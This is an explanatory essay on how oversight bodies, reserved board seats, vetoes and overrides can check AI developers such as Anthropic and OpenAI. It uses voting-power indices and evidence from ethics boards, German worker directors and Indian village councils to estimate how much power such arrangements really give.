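# Reserved Seats and Outside Override Powers in the Oversight of AI Developers

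## What is an oversight body for an AI developer, and what powers can it have?

An oversight body for an AI developer is a group that checks the developer's decisions on safety or the public interest. Some of these bodies are committees of the company's own directors. Others are trusts or nonprofit foundations with special rights over the company, or public authorities and examiners with no stake in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), an independent body that elects most of the company's directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Many such arrangements rely on reserved seats, which are places on a board or committee that only a specified group may fill or only a specified kind of person may hold.

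### Companies, shares and duties

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which sets the company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point to a weakness in this arrangement: many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them.

Each share in a company usually carries one vote. But a company can separate control from ownership by issuing classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing is an unusually elaborate example. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, public investors will buy Class A shares with one vote each, but all Class A holders together will have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders hold the other 50.1% through a single Class F share. The Trust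 holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither special share carries economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so the people who vote them gain nothing from those shares when profits rise.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. These duties are the same no matter who elected the director, so a trust that picks directors gains no right to tell them what to decide.

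Directors of an ordinary company generally have to justify spending on safety as good for shareholders in the end. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form Anthropic took under Delaware law, have more latitude because they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon commercial opportunities for this reason, NDTV Profit reports. But the directors decide how to balance these interests, and the public has no right to enforce that balance. A developer that wants someone else to hold its directors to the public purpose has to create a separate mechanism for doing so.

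### Why a developer would accept a check

Commercial pressure is the usual reason for creating an oversight body. Schuett and colleagues worry that this pressure tempts companies to cut corners on safety, and they note that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. New investors can also gradually shift a company's aims, which scholars call mission drift. Founders who foresee this may want to bind themselves or their successors before the money arrives. An outside check also makes a promise of caution more believable to staff, customers and governments, because the company can no longer drop the promise at will.

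There is a simpler worry too. Developers mostly test their own models, which leaves the same company as maker and chief examiner.

Governments have begun to impose some legal requirements. California's SB-53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The law does not require developers to create an oversight body, but a developer that describes one in its framework and then ignores it could be fined.

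### The powers, in rising order

The minimum power an oversight body can have is the right to see information. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Trust received reports on model capabilities and safeguards (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Access to information doesn't directly change any decision, but overseers need to see test results before they can object to them.

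A right to advise lets an oversight body contribute to a decision. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends next steps to the company's leaders, who can still decide without it.

A body with the power to delay can make the developer wait for a review but cannot refuse approval afterward. Schuett and colleagues raise this only as a possibility for AI releases. The closest recent arrangement is in the United States. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a scheme in June 2026 under which the government examines frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer can decline to wait.

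A veto is the power to block a decision. The Trust has one over its own special share. Before Anthropic's listing, the company's charter prevented anyone from converting that share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). This veto protects the Trust's position but does not cover the release of models.

An override goes further than a veto, because its holder can cancel or replace a decision that another body has already made. OpenAI's published framework allows its board to reverse a decision by the company's leaders and order a different course. An override could also withdraw a model that is already on sale, when it is too late to veto the release. Neither power helps much if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to copy. Either can serve as stop authority, the power to halt a training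 run, a release or a running system.

Appointment power is the right to choose or remove directors, and it gives its holder indirect influence over every decision the board makes. The Trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive and would have to find directors willing to do so.

The highest power is the power to change the rules, since whoever holds it can grant or abolish all the others. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the previous version, the board approved changes to the policy, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had only a right to be consulted. A company can protect an oversight body by requiring a large share of votes to change the rules behind the body's powers. Outsiders cannot check what share is required in the Trust's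 case, because the agreement that governs it is not public. loops guesses that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

This order ranks the powers by legal reach, which is a poor guide to their effect. Members of a purely advisory body can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave with them. A committee with a veto that hears of a release the night before has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but little real authority, meaning actual control over what happens. A stronger power also does not automatically include the weaker ones. The right to elect directors, for example, gives a body no right to block a model.

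### Within the board, beside the company, or outside it

A committee within the board has directors' powers and a director's access to company papers, but whoever controls the board can reshape it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. loops lists both men among the directors the Trust elected, so a body beside the company put the committee's members on the board.

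An oversight trust or foundation is legally separate from the company and has rights written into the company's charter or shares. Its members can have different interests from the shareholders'. Anthropic says the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. But they don't have daily contact with the company's work.

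Regulators and contracted supervisors oversee a developer from outside the company. A regulator's powers come from a statute that the developer cannot amend, while a contracted supervisor has only the powers the developer agreed to. Schuett and colleagues note that a contract can make an outside board's decisions legally binding, but that the worst legal consequence of defying them is liability for breach. The board can therefore make defiance expensive but cannot compel the developer to obey. One such board could serve several developers and build up expertise, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to sign up, because the commitment would be strong.

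Employees can also form an internal review group, and they will usually know the most. Management can disband such a group whenever it likes.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues (2023) define an "ethics board" as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Their five design choices for these boards also work as a checklist for oversight bodies in general.

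| Design choice | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Does the body advise directors, review releases, support risk assessments, check risk management, interpret the company's principles, or hear whistleblowers? |
| Legal structure | Is it part of the company or a separate entity with a contract? Does it have committees of its own? |
| Membership | Who appoints the first members and their successors, and how do members leave? How many are there, with what expertise, time and pay? |
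| Decision rules | What majority and what quorum (minimum attendance) does a decision need? Does the decision bind the company, and can the company override it? |
| Resources | How much money does the body have, and from whom? How does it get information and outside expertise? |

Mundane procedural details can strongly affect whether an oversight body is able to act. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the body will tend not to act. If only the company can call an urgent meeting, the body cannot respond to an emergency that the company would rather keep quiet. Control over funding gives the company similar leverage, which is why Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and several years in advance. The board is an outside panel that can overrule the company on Facebook and Instagram posts. Access to information is harder to secure through rules, because a company can withhold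 information, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise overseers to combine several sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees.

They also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if those teams assume the board will catch mistakes. They acknowledge that the checklist has gaps. It does not cover who oversees the board, and it treats the power to appoint company directors only as a possible extension, although that is now the Trust's main power.

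### How common these bodies are

The best count comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, mostly researchers at SaferAI. They scored the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter, 50% if it covered the matter moderately with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

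Two of the criteria directly concern oversight bodies. For a board committee that oversees risk decisions, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, Microsoft and the start-up Magic 10%, and the other seven developers zero. The study counts three developers as having such oversight, but two is the safer count because the third, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee at the time, according to the study itself. For an additional oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because of the Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% for a vague reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other ten scored zero.

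Most of the frameworks gave executives the final decision. OpenAI's framework made its leaders responsible for all final decisions, though the board could reverse them, and Anthropic's had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

These scores rate documents rather than conduct, and a developer may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that its framework had led readers to expect. The researchers checked only whether a framework described a committee, not whether the committee was any good. The scores also depend heavily on which document is chosen. OpenAI received a zero for a body outside the board, although its SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that stands above the company.

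The count is also becoming outdated, because the researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before KSL reported its new board committee. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company pledged technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the evaluator and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. If all six keep their word, board safety committees will become normal among the leading American developers. But the accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing.

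## How much power does a reserved seat or a veto give?

A group with a fifth of the seats on a board does not necessarily have a fifth of the power, and it may have none. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a measure needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Because every other country had an even number of votes, their votes in favor could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call a voter who cannot affect any outcome a dummy.

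Even a dummy, a voter whose vote can never change the outcome, ends up on the winning side half the time if everyone votes at random. An oversight body can therefore have a long record of decisions that went its way without having influenced any of them.

### Counting swings

The standard measures of voting power count how often a member's vote would change the outcome. A group of members is winning if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and losing otherwise. A member has a swing whenever joining a losing group would make it a winning one. On a committee of three that decides by majority, each member has two swings, one with each colleague.

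L. S. Penrose proposed a measure in 1946 that gives the chance of casting a decisive vote if all the other members vote by tossing coins. For a body of n members, the others can vote in 2^(n−1) ways, so:

Penrose measure of a member = the member's swings ÷ 2^(n−1)

The American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), but he wanted to compare members with each other:

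Banzhaf index of a member = the member's swings ÷ the swings of all members added together

Banzhaf used his index to attack the voting system of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives the six districts' votes as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2. A majority of the 115 votes was 58, so any two of the three largest districts could pass a measure. The other three districts' votes could never change the outcome, although one of those districts held 18% of the votes.

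Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had already taken a different route, through game theory. Imagine that members declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support first makes the group a winning one. There are n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), so:

Shapley-Shubik index of a member = the orders in which the member is pivotal ÷ n!

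Both indices add up to 1 across all the members.

### Reserved seats

Suppose a board has nine seats, two of them reserved for public-interest directors, and decides by a majority of five. If all nine directors vote independently, each has one-ninth of the power on either index, so the two reserved seats have two-ninths between them. But if the other seven always vote together, neither reserved director can change the outcome, and their power is zero.

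Most boards probably fall somewhere in between. If four of the seven vote as a bloc and the other three are independent, the bloc needs only one more vote. It then has two-thirds of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and each of the five remaining directors has one-fifteenth. The two reserved seats, 22% of the board, have 13% of the power. Reserved seats have the most power when the other directors disagree with each other. If the two reserved directors vote together and the other seven are independent, the pair's share rises to 25%.

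On a nine-member board with two reserved seats, adding a third or fourth would still leave the other directors able to outvote the reserved directors by voting together. A fifth would give the reserved directors full control if they voted together. A company that does not want to go that far can require a larger majority for particular decisions. If releasing a model needed eight of the nine votes, the seven other directors could not approve it without the vote of at least one reserved director.

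A single seat can also be powerful in the right position. Suppose a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, has two blocs of three and one independent member. A decision needs four votes, so neither bloc can pass one alone, but any two of the three players can. The three players can vote in six possible orders, and each is pivotal in two of them, so the independent member has one-third of the power with one-seventh of the seats. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* lists all six orders for a vote with the same structure, in which two states have 49 votes each and a third has two. German coal and steel companies use a similar design, with a neutral member between equal numbers of shareholder and employee representatives. The design gives the independent member little influence if the two blocs usually agree.

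### Vetoes and overrides

Suppose a board of five decides by majority, but an outside body must also consent. The outside body is pivotal whenever at least three directors come before it in the order, which happens when it is fourth, fifth or sixth of the six players. Each place is equally likely, so the outside body's Shapley-Shubik index is 3/6, or one-half. The five directors share the other half equally, so each has one-tenth.

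If all five directors together can override the veto, they have already passed the proposal when the outside body comes sixth. The outside body is then pivotal only in fourth or fifth place, so its index falls to 2/6, or one-third, and each director's rises to 2/15.

| Arrangement | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Nine seats, majority of five, seven directors voting as a bloc | Bloc 1, reserved seats 0 | Bloc 1, reserved seats 0 |
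| Two blocs of three and a single member, majority of four | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Board of five deciding by majority, with an outside veto | Veto holder 1/2, each director 1/10 | Veto holder 8/23 (35%), each director 3/23 (13%) |
| The same veto, which all five directors can override | Veto holder 1/3, each director 2/15 | Veto holder 3/10, each director 7/50 |

The indices give the veto different values because they measure different kinds of power. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the Shapley-Shubik index estimates a member's expected share of a fixed prize divided among the winners, while Penrose's measure estimates a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. They doubt that the idea of power as a share of a prize is coherent. For an AI developer, the usual question is whether to release a model. Directors do not divide a prize when a model is released, so Penrose's measure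 seems the better fit.

The Penrose measure and the Shapley-Shubik index also differ greatly on how much an override weakens a veto. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the Banzhaf index can only compare members under the same rule, so comparing a veto with and without an override requires the Penrose measure. By that measure, the override barely reduces the veto holder's chance of being decisive, from 16 in 32 to 15 in 32, because five directors voting by coin toss all vote yes only once in 32 times. The Shapley-Shubik index shows a much bigger loss because it puts the members in a random order, and all five directors come before the veto holder one time in six.

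Neither figure is reliable for a real board, because directors often agree. If the five directors always vote together, they can override every veto, and the outside body has no power. The unanimity requirement protects the veto only if at least one director is willing to vote against an override. The holder of a single reserved seat could cast that vote, so the seat could be very valuable here, even though it looked useless on the board of nine.

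### Preventing and initiating

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) separated a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The power to prevent is the share of successful proposals that the member could have defeated by voting the other way. The power to initiate is the share of failed proposals that the member could have passed by doing the same.

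With five directors and a veto that nobody can override, there are 64 ways for the six players to vote. The proposal passes in 16 of them and fails in 48. The veto holder could have stopped all 16 passes, so its power to prevent is 1, the maximum. It could have reversed 16 of the 48 failures by changing its vote, so its power to initiate is one-third. That figure overstates what the veto holder can initiate, because in all 16 cases a majority of the board already wanted the proposal and only the veto blocked it. The veto holder cannot make the directors pay for more safety tests, for example, or withdraw a model if they do not want to.

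An outside body that can veto a release can use that power to bargain. It could refuse the release until the company runs the tests it asks for, and a company that badly wants the release will probably run them. But this works only when the company needs the body's consent for something.

Vetoes also make it harder for the whole organisation to act. The board of five would pass half of all proposals if its members voted by coin toss, and adding the veto cuts this to a quarter. The United Nations Security Council is a more extreme case. *A Measurement of Political Power in Voting* puts the Shapley-Shubik index of each permanent member at 0.196, about a hundred times that of each other member. Yet under 3% of resolutions would pass if all 15 members voted by coin toss. Coleman found that the council's original structure left it almost unable to act and that enlargement reduced its power to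 act further.

An override by a large majority restores only a little of that power. Coleman estimated that Congress's right to override the president contributes about 6.6% of the total power of the United States to legislate. In the example of the five directors, the override adds one winning combination to the existing 16, a similar proportion.

### What happens by default

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone will accept, but cannot enlarge it. Tsebelis points out that whether this is good depends on the status quo.

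At an AI developer, the same veto can therefore work for caution or against it. Before a release, the public does not have the model, and each additional body that can refuse consent makes it more likely to stay that way. Once the model is on sale, it stays on sale unless the company withdraws it. If withdrawal requires the agreement of the chief executive, the board and an outside trust, any one of them can keep the model on sale. The same applies to stopping a training run already under way. To favour caution throughout, a company would need to let any one of these bodies order a halt, or make permission to operate expire unless all of them renew it.

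Counting vetoes can mislead, because a veto adds nothing if its holder's preferences lie between those of the existing veto players. Any change that the players on either side accept will also be acceptable to the one in the middle, whom Tsebelis calls "absorbed". His example is the French president's veto over government decrees, which matters a great deal when the opposing side controls parliament but has no effect when the president's own side does. A second safety committee with the same outlook as the first would also add nothing, unless it had better information.

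Vacancies can also give a single member a veto. Some rules require a majority of all members rather than of those who vote, so every absence counts as a no. Tsebelis calculates that with a quarter of members absent, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present, and with half absent it needs all of them. If an oversight body of five needs three votes to refuse a release and two of its seats are empty, any one of the remaining members can prevent a refusal.

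The evidence for the general theory comes from legislatures and is mixed. European governments relaxed their practice of unanimity in 1987 and, according to Tsebelis, then passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. But the political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party held both. Tsebelis replies, plausibly but after the fact, that 40 senators can block a bill by filibuster, so the minority party usually has a veto in either case.

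### What voting rules leave out

A veto holder's power depends partly on who writes the proposals, which the rules do not show. Tsebelis considers two players who must agree, where one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer picks the option it likes best among those the other will accept. In an AI company, management usually writes the release plan, so it can choose the fastest plan that the veto holder will accept. An overseer that could propose its own plan, or amend management's, would have more influence with the same formal vote.

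Persuasion can raise or lower a member's influence. Felsenthal and Machover note that a country's influence depends on its diplomatic skill, its political weight and how strongly each side cares about the matter. A director in a reserved seat whose vote can never decide the outcome may still persuade colleagues who respect her judgement, or be persuaded by them.

The indices also leave out members' interests. Directors who hold shares in the company have a common reason to favour a profitable release, so their votes will be correlated even if they never form a bloc. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* tested the indices' assumption of random voting against election data and rejected it. Felsenthal and Machover would answer that the assumption is meant to isolate the power that comes from the rules alone, not to forecast votes. Coleman similarly thought his own measures useful for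 predicting behaviour but insufficient on their own. The indices therefore work well for identifying a seat with no power under the rules, but much less well for showing that a seat has power in practice.

### Formal and real authority

Perhaps the most serious omission is information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who has the right to decide and an agent who proposes a project, as with a board and its management. Each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. A principal who learns this picks the project she prefers, but one who doesn't will approve whatever an informed agent suggests, because she expects it to be better than no project and fears choosing something worse herself. The agent then has real authority over the decision, even though formal authority stays with the principal.

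The principal's expected payoff is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

Here B is the value to the principal of her favourite project, E is the chance that she is informed, and e is the chance that the agent is. α is the fraction of B she can expect when the agent gets his way, so it measures how far their interests agree. The last term, g(E), is the effort she puts into becoming informed. Suppose a board is informed one time in five, management is always informed, and α is one-half. Before subtracting g(E), the board gets 0.2B from its own choices and 0.4B from management's, so two-thirds of what it gets comes from decisions that management effectively made.

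A veto is also limited by what its holder can detect. An outside body that detects one in five of the serious problems that reach it can stop at most one in five, even if its legal power is absolute. If it acts on only half of what it detects, it stops one in ten. It could stop more by refusing releases at random or refusing all of them, but it would then block sound models too and would probably soon lose its veto. The company may also fix some problems beforehand because it fears detection.

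Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the agent. A principal with too many matters to supervise learns less about each. Urgent decisions leave little time to investigate, and company directors who wait for the final documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. Intervention is also harder when authority is divided among several superiors who must all agree, or when reversing a decision would cause a large loss. In one version of their model, the agent may start a project without approval and the principal may stop it later at some loss to herself, so she intervenes only when she stands to gain more than she loses. A power to withdraw an AI model after release has this weakness, since customers will already depend on the model.

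Formal authority can even reduce the flow of information to the person who holds it. In the model, an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's withholds what he knows, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. Closer supervision also gives the agent less reason to investigate projects himself. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking improves behaviour. AI safety probably contains both kinds of problem. Breaking a published testing rule resembles embezzlement, while looking for an unknown danger in a new model takes initiative, which supervision can discourage.

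An uninformed principal can sometimes use a veto to obtain information. Aghion and Tirole show that if one of the possible projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until the agent gives her evidence that the proposed project is not that one. An oversight body could do the same by treating missing test results as grounds for refusal. This works only if the body can verify the evidence itself. If management can offer only assurances, the body must still rely on management's judgement.

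## Who should fill reserved seats, and who should choose them?

A rule that reserves a board seat must specify whom the holder represents, who selects the holder, and whether the holder owes loyalty to the group they represent or to the institution. Many rules specify only the first. If a developer's charter reserved a seat for "a public representative" without specifying the other two, the chief executive could pick the person, and nobody would know what that person should do when the public's interests conflicted with the company's.

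Workers know a developer's models best, but their income depends on the company. Outside experts can interpret test results, though they don't represent any particular group. The public and the groups most exposed to harm bear the risk, but neither has an obvious way to choose a representative. A government can appoint its own director and claim a democratic mandate for doing so.

Who chooses the holder of a reserved seat can matter more than which group the seat is for. Management could handpick a worker director, or workers could elect an outside scientist. Someone who needs management's approval for a second term has a reason to please management, whichever group the seat is for.

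A reserved seat can go to a delegate, who votes as the group she represents instructs, or to an independent member, who uses her own judgement about what is best for the institution. Directors' legal duties largely rule out delegates on the board, so a group that wants one would need a separate body with its own rights in the charter.

### Research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it starts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are non-scientific and at least one who is not otherwise affiliated with the institution and has no immediate family member who is. A single person can fill both places, according to Klitzman in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*. The minimum size of a board is five, so a board with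 one outsider and four insiders can satisfy the rule.

The regulations don't say who should choose these members or whom they should represent. Between 2007 and 2009, Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members at 34 of the 60 institutions he had approached, and found widespread confusion on both points. Boards tended to find their "community members" by word of mouth, and many were retired professionals such as lawyers and social workers. One had been the board's administrator and now worked for a company whose research the board reviewed. Some clergy promoted the institution's studies in church and helped it recruit subjects, serving the institution more than the people it experimented on.

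Even the word "non-scientist" is contested. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, points out in its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* that two agencies define it differently under almost identical rules. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a hospital's board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. His own doctor headed the board at the time. Butcher presents his scientific background as an advantage, and it probably helped him read the proposals. But a board that recruits such people gains expertise and loses the outside perspective that the seat was supposed to provide.

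Boards that look for a true representative can also choose badly. One interviewee told Klitzman that a board had trusted a Native American member to advise on research in Native communities and later found that the member knew little about it. Communities are often divided, so a single representative may speak for only one side.

The usual worry about such seats is tokenism, meaning that the outsider attends and votes but changes nothing. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members seldom served as a proposal's primary reviewer and were hesitant about the role. As secondary reviewers, they were less active than their colleagues. They contributed markedly more when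 they had no assigned role, and concentrated on what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members served more to provide a non-scientific view of the research than to represent the community.

Outside members say little partly for reasons that also apply to insiders. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially while everyone else said little. An ordinary seat on a busy committee seems to give whoever holds it little influence.

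Lack of expertise is a handicap, but schooling alone doesn't remove it. Klitzman cites an earlier survey of 32 outside and non-scientific members. Although 72% had advanced degrees, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their boards, and 78% wanted more training. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, seems to have done better. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* notes that the non-scientists on NIH's own boards reported contributing actively and feeling that others listened. These are all members' own accounts, and members can feel respected without having any effect. But the contrast suggests that the institution's conduct matters as well as the member's background.

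Outside members have the most influence where ignorance of the science is useful. Nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists surveyed for *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* thought their main duty was reviewing the consent form. A doctor who reads such a form easily cannot tell whether a patient would. One chair told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to community members' opinions on consent forms, and postpones a study if the form is unclear. An AI developer could similarly ask outside members to judge whether its public account of a model's risks matches the test results, which insiders are poorly placed to do.

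How the institution describes the seat may also affect the holder's confidence. One of the 38 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which are panels that speak for a community. The non-scientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory members saw themselves as experts on their communities. A seat for "an expert on fraud against the elderly" might therefore attract a more assertive member than a seat for "a layperson".

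Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members makes an ethics board most effective, so we can't tell from medicine how many outsiders an AI oversight body should have. Ethics boards also protect identifiable people who have agreed to take part in a study, and a former participant can plausibly speak for them. But a frontier model could harm people who have never used it, who are not on any list and have no common spokesperson.

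### Worker directors in Germany

German law is much clearer about who selects the holders. Larger German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors, pays and dismisses the executives. The supervisory board is often involved in big decisions too, such as large investments. The workforce elects its representatives on the supervisory board by secret ballot. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, describe three levels of representation:

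- In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board.
- In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half under a law of 1976, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break ties.
- In coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000, a law of 1951 gives the two sides equal numbers.

The chair's casting vote prevents deadlock by letting the shareholders win whenever the two sides divide, so workers have half the seats but cannot block anything unless a shareholder representative joins them. The coal and steel boards instead rely on a neutral member, whom the other members nominate with support from both sides. Because the neutral member can decide a divided vote, that appointment is the most important on the board. An AI developer could combine equal numbers of investors' directors and public-interest directors with a neutral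 member. If the investors alone chose that member, they would have nearly the same advantage as a casting vote would give them.

Once elected, worker directors have the same standing as the shareholders' directors. Most also sit on their company's works council, which represents employees and negotiates with management. Few arrangements give a group so much control over its representatives. If reserved seats let a group use a company for its own benefit, higher wages should be the first sign.

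Jäger and colleagues tested this using a 1994 change in German law. Until then, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of its board seats. A last-minute political compromise abolished the requirement for small stock corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. The researchers compared companies founded within two years of the cutoff, using social security records for wages and company accounts for output and capital. Because the date was arbitrary and founders had little warning, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. They found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to escape the rule, or that companies with worker directors closed more often.

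Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. The estimated increases ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparisons ruled out increases above 4%. Companies with worker directors had more fixed capital, although critics of worker representation had predicted that investment would suffer. Their output per worker was also 2% to 8% higher, though the researchers are cautious about the size of the gain. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, a summary of the study, adds that worker directors did not appear to lower profits or make it harder to raise outside money.

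These findings could mean that worker directors behaved responsibly and helped the two sides cooperate, in which case AI investors have little to fear from reserved seats. They could also mean that a third of the seats gives a group almost no power to get what it wants. If workers with a third of the seats could not raise their own pay, public-interest directors with a third may not be able to delay a profitable release. The findings on investment favour the first interpretation, and those on wages fit either. Jäger and colleagues note that most supervisory boards reportedly decide unanimously, so worker directors may have influence that a count of votes would miss.

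Studies of stronger representation are less rigorous, but they hint that the number of seats matters. Jäger and colleagues cite a study by Jan Svejnar, who compared the coal, steel and mining industries with others after the 1951 law and found that average wages were about 6% higher, though industry averages can differ for many other reasons. Another study found that the 1976 law, which gave the chair a casting vote, had only small effects on labour costs.

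None of this research measured safety. Most of the companies in the 1994 comparison had fewer than 500 employees, and none faced a decision like releasing a frontier model. The comparison is most useful as evidence against the claim that reserving a minority of seats will deter investors.

In Germany, worker directors have full rights to information, and some who also sit on works councils say that what they learn on the board helps them there. An employer may see this as a leak, but workers may see it as the purpose of the seat. A leak could do more harm at an AI company, because board papers could describe security weaknesses or dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model. A duty of confidentiality reduces the risk, but it also stops representatives from telling their group what they did and why, so the group cannot judge whether to re-elect them. A developer could ease the conflict by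 keeping technical details secret while letting representatives publish their votes and reasons. It could also give them a protected right to take concerns to a regulator.

### Reserved leadership in Indian villages

The best-known randomised evidence on reserved positions comes from village councils in India. Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved a third of council head posts for women, and officials chose the councils at random. Only women could stand for the reserved posts, but both men and women voted. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared what reserved and unreserved councils built, using data on 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan.

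The reservation changed how councils spent money. In both states, women had complained about drinking water more often than men, and councils with a reserved headship invested more in it. These councils also invested more in roads in West Bengal, where roads concerned women more than men, but less in Rajasthan, where men complained about roads more than women did. Chance decided which villages had a reserved post, so differences between the villages themselves are unlikely to explain the changes in spending.

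This is strong evidence that a rule about who may hold a post can change decisions, even when the whole electorate chooses the holder. But the women led their councils, while a public-interest director usually has one vote among many. The American recordings also suggest that leading the group matters, since chairs dominated the ethics boards' meetings. A developer that wanted a reserved position to matter could reserve the chair of its safety committee, or have the holder present each release to the board.

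In the villages, researchers could also learn what women wanted from their complaints, and wells and roads are easy to count. AI oversight has no similar record of what the public wants a developer to do about a model with uncertain risks, so a representative could hold the right post and still have little idea whose wishes to carry out.

### A second chamber for workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) proposes giving AI workers far more than a minority of seats. Each company would have a second chamber representing its workers, alongside the board representing its investors. The two would jointly elect the top management, and the workers' chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras compares the present arrangement, in which only the investors' board governs, to a Britain governed by the House of Lords alone.

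Her main argument is that AI changes quickly and people inside the companies learn about new risks long before regulators do. Rules written from outside are therefore likely to be clumsy or late, and companies may capture the regulators who write them. Whistleblower protection helps only after something has gone wrong, and companies can weaken it by offering generous severance in exchange for silence. Workers with a formal vote could object before a decision was made.

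Reserving seats for workers answers the objection about expertise better than any other proposal. It also addresses the gap between formal and real authority, because workers run the tests and don't have to wait for management to report the results. But workers who know about a danger may not want to prevent it. AI workers often own shares in their employer, so a delayed release can cost them money, and many joined because they wanted to build the technology. Ferreras assumes that workers hold the ethical concerns that society wants to see in AI development, but she offers no evidence that a majority would vote on those concerns when their own wealth was at stake.

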